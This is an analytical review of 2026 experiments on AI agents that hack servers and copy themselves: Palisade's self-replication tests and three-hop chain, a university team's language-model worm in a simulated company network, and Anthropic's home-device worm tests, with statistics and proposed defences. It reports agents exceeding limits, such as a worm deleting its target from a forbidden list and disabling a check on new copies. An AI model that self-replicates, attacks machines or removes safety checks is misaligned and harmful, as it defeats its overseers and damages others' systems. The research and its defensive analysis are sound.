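Exploiting a flaw can, however, be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advance in finding flaws is less certain, because earlier models were already good at it and companies were spending much more on the search. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that some small open-weight models can recognise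 several of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Even if they can, the crash experiments suggest that a small model may recognise a flaw and still be unable to exploit it. Luo and colleagues' agents did not search code for flaws or build exploits, since they had no source code and took their exploits from the library.

### General ability and hacking ability

Luo and colleagues found that models with higher scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, also tended to break into more servers. Among the 14 models with a LiveBench score, the correlation was 0.886 on servers with one added service and 0.830 on servers with three, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line fit to the LiveBench scores accounts for 78% and 69% of the variation in success. With only 14 models the estimates are rough, and the 95% intervals for the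 correlations run from about 0.67 to 0.96 and from 0.53 to 0.94.

The obvious explanation is that planning, using tools and learning from errors help with hacking as they do with other work. Anthropic supports this explanation, reporting that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview's hacking skills and that they emerged from general improvements in areas such as code and reasoning. A correlation across models cannot prove it, because newer models may also have seen more security material in training.

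Mai and colleagues chose their 30 flaws by the same rule, but they used a harness designed for hacking, with many more packaged exploits and five attempts per server. Qwen3-4B broke in 137 times, compared with 128 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, and 91 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score may reflect a poor fit with the harness. In another harness that Mai and colleagues tested, it wrote longer, more complex commands that the software could not handle. Refusals do not explain the score, since GPT-5 declined only 11 of 1,150 attempts.

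General ability seems to matter most when the model has to do most of the work itself. A specialised harness with packaged exploits can make up for much of what a weaker model lacks, but not all of it, as Qwen3-1.7B broke into only 67 servers. Qwen3-30B also depended heavily on the harness to manage its record of the attack, and without that help it failed on 79 of the 118 servers it could otherwise break into. Mai and colleagues call their system practical on a laptop, but they ran it on a server with eight gaming graphics cards and inferred from the models' size that a laptop could run them.

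The models that Luo and colleagues tested came out between June 2024 and December 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro has since matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came second in this test, on short hacking tasks from AISI. Models near the size of Qwen3-32B have improved too. On the four hardest tasks set by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 1 of 12 runs in version 3.5 and 4 of 12 in version 3.6. Version 3.8 succeeded in 4 of 12 runs at 16-bit precision and 8 of 12 at 8-bit precision, partly because the compressed model ran faster. All three versions are newer than Qwen3-32B, so a current model of that size would probably break into more than 23% of the 300 servers.

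## A model that breaks in and installs a copy of itself

An agent that controls a server can use it to run a copy of its own model, which could then attack other machines. In May 2026, the security lab Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into a server over the network, copy an open-weight model onto it and start the model there. Qwen3.6-27B did this with its own weights in 33% of the runs where it did not refuse. The closed model GPT-5.4 had the same success rate, but on a different task. The targets were deliberately easy, and Qwen3.6-27B ran on an 80 GB data-centre GPU.

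### The task

Earlier studies had tested only parts of this process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the report on the Palisade experiment, cites work by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts, but onto a machine it could already access. Black and colleagues scored the necessary skills in separate exercises. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged from these two studies that a substantial gap remained between completing the parts and replicating under realistic conditions. The Palisade experiment combined the parts, but not under realistic conditions.

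Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones. To complete the break-in, the agent had to find the target's website, obtain a login, use it to enter the server and confirm that it had full control. It then had to find the model's files, transfer the weights, start the model on the target and get an answer from it. A run counted as a success once the copy answered, whether or not it went on to attack anything.

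The only hard part of the break-in was working out what was wrong with the website, which the agent had to do by itself with ordinary network tools and no library of ready-made exploits. The agent got its target from the instructions. Air and colleagues built each website with a single, easily exploited vulnerability and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. Exploiting the vulnerability exposed a login for the whole server, which they acknowledge real websites rarely do. Almost every agent that logged in then had full control, so the experiment hardly tested privilege escalation.

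The target also had the graphics cards and disk space that the copy needed. In most runs, the attacker and target were containers on the same physical server.

### Results by model

The table shows results for the first target. In all but the last column, the rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Hardware | Full control | Working copy | Working copy, refusals included |
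|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | one 80 GB card | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one 80 GB card | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one 80 GB card | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | two 80 GB cards | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 34 of 36 (94%) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
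| GPT-5 | closed | 45 of 47 (96%) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 37 of 37 (100%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 36 of 36 (100%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

Closed models cannot access their own weights, so the GPT and Claude agents installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their runs measure how well they can break in and set up a large model, not whether they can copy themselves.

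The most widely reported result was the rise in success rate from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the researchers' view that this rise closely tracked improvements in hacking and coding. But Opus 4 already gained full control of this target every time, so the whole improvement came from copying and starting the model, which is ordinary system administration. Open-weight models did improve at breaking in. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained full control in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor of the same size.

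### Why breaking in and copying came apart

Breaking in took a short search for one flaw. Copying the model took longer and involved moving a very large file, installing software compatible with the model and the graphics card, and waiting for the model to load. The number of runs that reached each stage shows that the models failed at different points in this process.

| Model | Full control | Second agent started | Model files found | Weights copied | Model started | Copy answered |
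|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | not used | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | not used | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Air and colleagues split the open-weight models' work between two agents. The first broke in, then started a second agent and passed it the login, so the second had an empty context window for the copying. The closed models could do both jobs in one session.

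Some models lost many runs at the handover to the second agent. Qwen3.5-122B had full control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15, and 9 of those ended with a working copy. If all 30 had reached the second agent and succeeded at the same rate, the model would have produced 18 copies in 47 runs, or 38% instead of 19%. By the same calculation, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have risen from 13% to 32%. Qwen3.6-27B lost only one run at the handover. It used the same harness as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the harness alone can't explain the difference between them.

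Qwen3.6-27B had trouble later, when starting the copied model. It copied the weights in all 27 runs that reached the second agent but got the model running in only 16. GPT-5.4 had the same difficulty, starting the model in 12 of the 29 runs where it copied the weights.

Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to full context windows and transfers that timed out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is hard to maintain for a local agent, because fitting a long task into a limited context window is part of its job, and a home machine has less room for context. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) likewise reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

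### Refusals and denominators

Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of runs or in 7%, depending on whether the 77 runs it refused count. The two rates are related as follows:

success rate over all runs = share of runs not refused × success rate in those runs

For Qwen3.5-122B, this is 47/124 × 9/47 = 9/124, or 7%. Qwen3.6-27B refused less often, so its rate falls only from 33% to 27%. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so its rate falls from 33% to 15%.

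Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what an open-weight model can do for a determined operator, who can respond to a refusal by trying again or altering the model. Counting them shows how the published model behaved in the researchers' runs and how many runs each success took. It also makes more sense for a closed model, because the operator cannot retrain it and the provider can close the account. An attacker choosing between the two might therefore reasonably compare Qwen3.6-27B's 33% with GPT-5.4's 15%.

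The success rate over all runs isn't a fixed property of a model either, because it depends on how the researchers worded the task. They used many versions of the instructions, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. The researchers suspect that the third target's name, which appeared in the instructions, caused the additional refusals. Between the first target and the second, the model's success rate rises from 7% to 9% if refusals count as failures, but falls from 19% to 9% if they are left out.

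Leaving out refusals also assumes that the refused runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. Without that assumption, the success rates are much less certain. If Qwen3.6-27B had attempted the 11 runs it refused, its success rate over all 59 runs would have been between 27% (if all 11 failed) and 46% (if all 11 succeeded). For GPT-5.4, the range is 15% to 71%.

The number of successful break-ins is a third possible denominator. Once it had full control, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 28 runs (57%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) for GPT-5.4. This gap may not mean that the smaller model was better at copying, because each model's successful break-ins are a different selection of runs. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It measured how well 4-bit and 8-bit versions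 of a Llama model recovered from tool failures. When each version was scored only on the tasks it could complete without a tool failure, the 4-bit version led by 17.5 percentage points. On the nine tasks that both could complete, they were level. Over the whole process, the 8-bit version led by 28.3 points because it could complete many more tasks when no tool failed.

### What "matches GPT-5.4" can mean

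Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4. Both models had an observed rate of one third, but the samples were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B (16 of 48 runs) and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 (12 of 36). The interval for the difference between them runs from about 20 percentage points in GPT-5.4's favour to 19 in Qwen's.

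Showing that two rates are practically the same requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this test on compressed models, with a margin of 7.5 percentage points and 456 runs per version. With success rates near 33%, passing a test with that margin would take more than 200 independent runs of each model, even if the observed rates were identical.

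The two tasks also differed, which more runs would not change. Qwen3.6-27B had to install a 27-billion-parameter model on one card, while GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times that size, with about 119 GB of weights, on two cards. The harnesses differed too, and GPT-5.4 worked alone while Qwen handed over to a second agent. Both models reached 33%, but GPT-5.4 gained full control in 94% of runs and then usually failed to install the model, while Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in only 58% but more often installed the model once it had control. Their results might therefore differ on targets that are harder to break into.

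### Three hops across four machines

A copy can in principle attack the next machine and install another copy there. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started the agent on the Canadian machine and did not intervene after that. The agent broke into the next machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on its original instructions, and each new copy did the same. The three targets had different vulnerabilities. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per target. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still working.

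However, no copy had to search for a victim, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name in the instructions led to the next target. Every machine had an 80 GB data-centre GPU.

One completed chain shows the sequence is possible, but not how often it works. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, independently of the others, a three-hop chain would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

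Air and colleagues measured rates for later hops only with Qwen3.5-122B. After a successful copy, they saved the state of the compromised machine and started many attempts on the next target from it. Leaving out refusals, the copy succeeded in 10 of 114 runs on the second target (9%) and 6 of 94 on the third (6%). The model gained full control of the second target in 94% of runs and of the third in 96%, so most failures again came after the break-in. On the third target, only 29 of the 90 runs with full control started the second agent.

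Each of these rates applies only if the previous hop succeeded. Multiplying all three (19% × 9% × 6%) gives about 0.1%, or one complete chain in roughly 900 if every copy gets a single attempt. A copy that can keep trying has much better odds, and in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, repeated attempts by many copies made up for the fragility of each one.

Palisade also published a simulator of how such copies might spread. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The researchers call this figure an upper limit. Copies that each made one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time would reach about the same number, since 1.81^16 is roughly 13,000. But each copy would have to be as capable as Opus 4.6, and the copies that Opus installed in the experiment were Qwen3.5-122B. At that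 model's 19% success rate, the same 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies.

Outside experts found the rapid rise in success rates more novel than the method. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the agent "a worm with a planner attached". The consultant Jeff Watkins describes the intrusion steps as fairly standard and is more concerned about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Live Science also reports that moving such large files through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle but note that companies working with AI routinely move files of this size. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without instructions to do so, instead of copying them from the attacking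 machine.

### Would it work on a gaming card?

Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware", citing Epoch AI's limit of about 40 billion parameters for a 32 GB gaming card. But that limit assumes 4 bits per parameter, and at 16 bits the model's weights are too large for such a card. They did not test the model on a gaming card, so evidence on whether a compressed version would do as well has to come from other tasks.

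The closest evidence suggests that the compressed model may perform about as well as the original. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B itself at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer-service jobs that required many tool calls. It scored 96.3% at 16 bits and 96.9% at 4 bits on telecom tasks, and 53.3% and 54.2% on retail tasks, with no significant rise in errors.

Final scores can hide damage from compression, though. When Jang and colleagues compressed another model, Gemma 4 31B, to 4 bits, its telecom score barely changed, but the share of its tool calls that requested a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allowed ten failed calls per job, which let the model recover. When only two were allowed, the compressed version scored about 17 points lower than the uncompressed one. A real break-in may allow fewer mistakes if a few failed logins lock an account. Qwen3.6-27B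 made few such tool-call errors at any precision.

Copying a model takes longer than most of these tasks. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) tested the later Qwen3.8-27B on programming tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, about as long as one hop in Palisade's chain. Versions quantized to around 4 bits kept most or all of the original's performance. Most published versions at 3 bits or fewer solved at most 72% as many tasks as the original, but Kim's own method avoided this loss at 3 and 2.5 bits.

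Compression may also affect how a model handles commands that might hang. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B often set a time limit on such commands at 16 bits. At 8 bits it set none on one task, and in two of three runs a command that never finished blocked the agent until the harness ended the run. The researchers only hypothesise that compression caused this, but a similar lapse could easily ruin a job that involves long file transfers and waiting for a model to load.

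Smaller files would shorten the transfer. Over a 100-megabit connection, the 16-bit weights (54 GB) take 72 minutes to send and the 4-bit weights (13.5 GB) take 18 minutes.

These results suggest that a 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B on a 32 GB card would break into the same easy targets about as often as the version Palisade tested. Its success at installing a copy is harder to predict. Even with 80 GB available, the agent failed to start the model in 11 of 27 runs, and on a gaming card it would have to fit the weights, the context and the supporting software into much less memory.

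The target would also need a suitable graphics card. Air and colleagues note that few servers reachable from the internet have one, and they think finding those servers is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread. A 13.5 GB model could run on many gaming PCs, but most home computers do not host a public website for an agent to break into.

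## Worms that carry their own model: a laboratory network and cheap home devices

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. WannaCry, a worm from 2017, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Like other conventional worms, it used a fixed set of flaws, so patching them was enough to stop it. A worm with its own language model could work out a different attack for each machine. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built such a worm and released it 15 times in a simulated company network. Over a week, it took control of 23 of the 33 machines on average, although about two thirds of its attempts failed. Its model needed a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, and nobody was defending the network. In October 2026, Anthropic studied a much slower kind of worm that would live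 on cheap home devices. The models small enough for such devices could not yet spread by themselves, even when no passwords were required.

### Seven days in a simulated company

The network consisted of virtual machines that imitated Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller devices such as a printer and a camera. Guan and colleagues planted at least one vulnerability on each. Some were published flaws in particular programs, and others were general mistakes, such as default passwords or missing access checks. The agent began on one machine inside the network and had no information about the others. On each new target it had to find a vulnerability, gain administrator rights and start a copy of itself, which then looked for more targets. At least two machines came with an ordinary login, so there the agent only had to escalate its privileges, as in the TU Wien studies.

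Guan and colleagues do not name the model, but they describe it as a publicly available one from 2025, quantised to fit on a single 80 GB card and otherwise unaltered. The agent relied heavily on its harness, which supplied technical knowledge suited to the situation, kept a memory of what the agent and its copies had found, and checked for errors such as repeating a failed approach. The researchers withhold the details because they could help someone build a real worm.

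| Stage | Average per run | Share of all 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Copy started | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network and copied itself to 61.8% of it, but these percentages have different bases. The first is the 23.1 machines exploited divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm identified, while the second is 20.4 machines out of all 33. The worm exploited 70% of the whole network. A setup error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs, so the worm exploited about 71% of the machines it could have.

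The worm copied itself through about five generations on average and seven at most. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry had no such delay because it replayed the same attack everywhere.

### How unreliable attempts add up

In a single attempt, the agent identified the right flaw 82% of the time. It did about as well with general mistakes (83%) as with published flaws (80%), even though a database lists only the published ones by program and version.

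Exploiting the flaw was harder. Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate, but their results for individual machines add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. The 44% may cover only attempts in which the agent had already identified the flaw, since 44% of 82% is 36%, close to the observed 34%. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 467*, similarly puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. Clark considers that high enough to be concerning and low enough to make the experiment a useful test for future open-weight models.

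In 66% of the exploitation failures, the agent picked a suitable technique but carried it out wrongly. It misplaced a quotation mark, chose a wrong setting, or completed one step and failed to use the result in the next. In another 25%, it knew the kind of flaw but could not find exactly where it was on the machine. Once the agent had identified the flaw, it succeeded 72% of the time at Linux privilege escalation, but only 34% to 49% of the time against web applications, Windows machines and targets that required a password from elsewhere. On web applications, it often invented pages that did not exist and wasted steps trying to use them.

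A failed attempt was seldom final, because another copy of the worm could try the same machine later. That copy reasoned from scratch, and sometimes it had a password that another copy had found in the meantime. Grouping the 33 machines by how often a single attempt succeeded shows the effect of these retries, assuming that the worm took over each machine at most once per run.

| Success rate per attempt | Machines | Attempts | Takeovers | Share of runs in which the machine fell |
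|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 15 | 283 | 197 (70%) | 92% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 403 | 121 (30%) | 67% |
| Under 20% | 6 | 310 | 19 (6%) | 21% |

Retries helped most with the 12 machines in the middle group. A single attempt on one of these machines succeeded 30% of the time, but the worm made an average of 2.2 attempts on each machine per run and eventually took it over in 67% of runs. Across all machines, the worm took over 23 per run with retries, compared with about 15 if it had tried each machine once at the same per-machine success rates.

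Almost a third of all attempts targeted the six hardest machines, and few of these succeeded. On two of the machines, 101 of 103 attempts failed. Retrying helped little here because each new copy had the same gaps in its knowledge as the last. Retries also increase the risk of detection, which the experiment did not measure. The worm made about 44 failed attempts per run, some of which left the target program unresponsive. In a company with working alarms, each failed attempt would have been a chance to notice the worm.

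### Does a small model lack knowledge or judgement?

Guan and colleagues argue that models able to run on a single graphics card already make good enough decisions to attack a network, and that they mostly lack information, such as the exact form an exploit has to take. If this is right, an attacker can make up for much of a small model's weakness by giving it a good reference library, and tests of the model without that library will understate the danger.

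Their best evidence comes from three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training, so the harness supplied public information about the flaws during the run. The agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), compared with 32% on the other 30 machines. For two of the three flaws, a single document with published exploit instructions was enough. The model can clearly act on knowledge it did not learn in training, but the higher success rate is probably partly due to the flaws themselves. One has a public exploit that works almost every time, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts against that flaw.

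The failures fit the argument less well. In the most common one, the model correctly identified a flaw but wrote a malformed exploit for it, even though the harness was meant to supply the missing technical details. Guan and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of mechanical precision. This is a different weakness from a lack of knowledge or judgement, and a reference library may not fix it.

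Guan and colleagues report that the model on its own persisted with hopeless approaches and attempted steps in the wrong order, so they built the harness to prevent both. Success with the harness therefore can't show that the model's own judgement was sufficient.

The researchers did not test the system without the supplied knowledge but with the other help, or the reverse, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. They also did not run a larger model in the same harness. Probst and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a smaller model and a simpler task, and found that reference documents added little. That is some evidence against the knowledge explanation, though documents about flaws the model has never encountered may well help more than documents about familiar ones.

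### Checking the takeovers

A worm that can edit its own code can also corrupt its own records, so Guan and colleagues logged in to every machine after each run and looked for running copies and other traces. They tested separately whether the worm's access to a machine carried administrator rights. They reported only the takeovers on which the worm's records and these outside checks agreed.

In some runs, the agent found a list of machines it was not allowed to attack and removed its intended target from the list. In others, it edited out a safety check that prevented new copies from starting. The isolation around the network held in every case because the researchers had placed it outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach it.

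The figures for identifying flaws and the breakdown of why attempts failed rest on weaker evidence, because a language model compared the agent's guesses with the planted flaws and classified the failures. This is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of long records, but it is more prone to error than confirming a login to the machine.

Guan and colleagues left out of their results one run in which they had accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread very quickly. When the researchers shut it down, they missed one copy, which spread through the network again. The accident involved little skill at exploiting flaws, but it shows how much damage a badly stored password file can do.

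### Whose computers did the thinking

In the main runs, every copy of the worm sent its requests to a shared pool of graphics cards, because Guan and colleagues had 30 cards for 15 simultaneous runs. The worm is supposed to run on stolen hardware instead, at no cost to the attacker. When it took over a machine, it copied its own software there but not the model. It managed this on 88% of the machines it controlled, with the help of tools that handled the routine installation. Before the researchers added those tools, the agent kept making errors at this stage.

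In a separate test on the five machines they had designated as having a graphics card, they gave the agent administrator logins and asked it to install the model and start a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 82%. On the same machines, it made an ordinary copy without the model in 30 of 32 attempts.

No run therefore completed the whole loop of breaking in, installing the model on a stolen card and using that card to attack the next machine. Palisade's chain did, but against much easier targets. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool does not inflate the worm's overall spread, because a copy that fails to install the model can fall back on an existing one, but they concede that the pool may have made the worm faster. Since they stopped each run after seven days, while the number of infected machines was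 still rising, a slower worm would have infected fewer machines by then.

How well the loop would work elsewhere depends on finding suitable cards. Five of the 33 machines counted as having one. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre cards shipped over four years, but that total doesn't measure how many ordinary company networks contain one. The travel agency from the earlier example almost certainly wouldn't have one. Every copy there would need a connection to a model elsewhere, and blocking that connection would leave the copies unable to choose their next action.

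The network was easy in other ways. Every machine had an exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software, intrusion detection or an active firewall. A real network would also contain many secure machines, on which the worm would waste time. But the researchers deliberately left out any means of hiding, which a criminal would add. The experiment measures how well the agent attacks vulnerable machines, not how long it would survive in a company that monitored its network.

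### Fifteen streaming boxes

Guan's worm needs expensive cards. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, asked whether a worm could run on insecure household devices instead. They tested parts of the process in separate experiments.

| Question | Model | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cheap devices run a useful model? | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 15 Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
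| Can a small model set up unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B | nine types, from small developer boards to data-centre chips | worked on eight |
| Can a model spread from device to device? | GLM-5.2 | eight simulated Android devices | reached all eight in four of five trials |

The 15 boxes were off-brand streaming devices that cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the 26-billion-parameter model was too large for any one box, so Zhou and Freeman split it across all 15, putting two layers on each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 18 words a minute.

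In the hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B got a language model running on machines including Macs, small developer boards and a PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card. The model it installed was Llama 3.1 8B, according to 24tv.ua's *Цього разу не до жартів*, although some reports describe the test as a model setting itself up. The result is still relevant to home hardware because it means a 9-billion-parameter model can deal with unfamiliar machines that nobody has written an installation script for.

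GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the full sequence of finding a device, copying files to it, starting a model there and moving on. In the fifth trial it reached seven of the eight devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters, more than a terabyte of data. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices, so the copies it left behind were much less capable than GLM-5.2.

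The break-in was also trivial, since every device had a maintenance interface open to anyone on the network without a password. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The setup favors the worm, but some cheap boxes do leave the factory with this interface open, as volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* points out. With only five trials, the rate of complete success could be from about 38% to 96%.

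No small model spread between real devices in any of these experiments. The model that could spread was too large for the devices, and the smaller ones could not complete the sequence.

### Notes helped, an adviser did not

Two other results from the hardware test are relevant to the argument that small models mainly lack knowledge. When Qwen3.5-9B could read notes from earlier attempts, its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. When it could consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger closed model, 24tv.ua reports no marked improvement. Smaller models in the spreading test could also ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they did not manage to use this option meaningfully.

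The notes support Guan and colleagues' position. With its parameters unchanged, the model became much more reliable when it was given information about what had already worked or failed. If the small model had lacked only knowledge, the adviser should have helped at least as much. But to benefit from an adviser, an agent has to recognise that it is stuck, describe its problem correctly and apply the answer, all of which take judgement. Notes take less judgement to use because the agent has them from the start.

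Together, the two studies suggest a narrower version of the knowledge argument. Outside knowledge can help a small model a lot when the harness selects what is relevant and supplies it at the right moment, but it helps much less when the model has to recognise what it needs and ask for it.

### Days per device

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm running at the speed of the streaming boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device with Qwen3.5-9B, and 71 to 150 hours with the larger Gemma model. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma would produce roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time. A gaming card running at 30 tokens per second would produce that much in one to two hours, so the long setup times are due much more to the boxes' low speed than to the length of the task.

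Even a large number of infected boxes would provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, most of them Android TV boxes. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the Gemma model, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman estimate that these copies together would produce no more output than about 40 H100 data-centre cards.

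Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' time, even at the fastest setup speed. But the copies would work in parallel. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days per doubling, provided that the worm never ran short of vulnerable devices and nobody interfered. Neither condition is likely to hold that long, particularly as the worm would be sending files of several gigabytes to devices that normally receive video.

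### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks general ability. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to pass the test, so the ability needed may be somewhat below its level, in which case small models would pass sooner. But a small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still be worse at long, error-prone jobs like this one.

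The forecast's deadline has not yet passed, and the relevant evidence comes from other tasks. In Palisade's chain, five months before the forecast, a model with under 30 billion parameters had already completed a full cycle, though against easy targets. García-Carrasco and colleagues also found that successive Qwen models of that size got better at reproducing difficult flaws. These results make the forecast look plausible, though neither involved weak hardware.

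Even if the forecast comes true on time, a worm on streaming boxes would not follow immediately, because a model near the 30-billion-parameter limit would still need a group of boxes working together and would produce well under one word per second. A gaming PC with a 24 or 32 GB graphics card could run the same model by itself at a useful speed, so the forecast matters sooner for PCs than for the devices in Anthropic's headline.

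### What the two teams propose

Neither team tested a defence, so their proposals rest on general security practice and on experience with earlier malware.

Guan and colleagues recommend that companies limit how far an intruder can move through their networks. Dividing a network into segments reduces the number of machines an infected one can reach, and requiring a fresh login check for every request limits what an intruder can do from a machine it has taken over. Their laboratory network had neither protection, which they call a worst case. They also want companies to use AI agents to look for weaknesses before an attacker does, and to test and install patches faster. Patching a single flaw was enough against WannaCry, but it would stop this worm only on machines with no other way in.

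The worm spread slowly enough in these experiments that a company that noticed it on the second or third day could still have saved most of the network. The prototype was also easy to notice, because it made unusual connections and tried the same passwords on machine after machine. Guan and colleagues warn that both advantages may shrink, since faster models would speed up the worm and an attacker could instruct the agent to cover its tracks.

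Cleaning machines one at a time may not be enough, because the surviving copies keep the passwords they have collected and can retake a repaired machine. In the accidental run with the leaked passwords, one overlooked copy restarted the whole outbreak. Defenders would therefore need to isolate the infected machines at the same time and change the passwords before reconnecting them.

For home devices, Zhou and Freeman give more of the work to internet providers and manufacturers. Providers could look for large model files arriving on streaming boxes and for unusual traffic between devices, and could set up decoy devices to capture copies of a worm. They could also quarantine infected customers by cutting them off until the problem is fixed. Some evidence for quarantine comes from Mirai, a 2016 botnet that spread through default passwords. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that quarantine by providers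 cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notification.

Manufacturers could ship devices with safer settings, and the United Kingdom already bans default passwords. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that Anthropic's proposals place the burden on everyone except AI developers, and argued for making companies liable for their products. Schneier also rejected the idea that such a worm would be unstoppable, since anyone can turn a device off, but the owner first has to know that it is infected. Schneier concedes that buyers cannot tell which devices are safe. Many cheap devices never receive security updates, so the only way to fix a flaw is to replace the device.

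## How far the best downloadable models get in simulated company networks

The most capable open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, but on servers they are now only months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, the model that spread across Anthropic's simulated devices, was about four months behind on short tasks and about seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, completed that attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and both models started with access to it.

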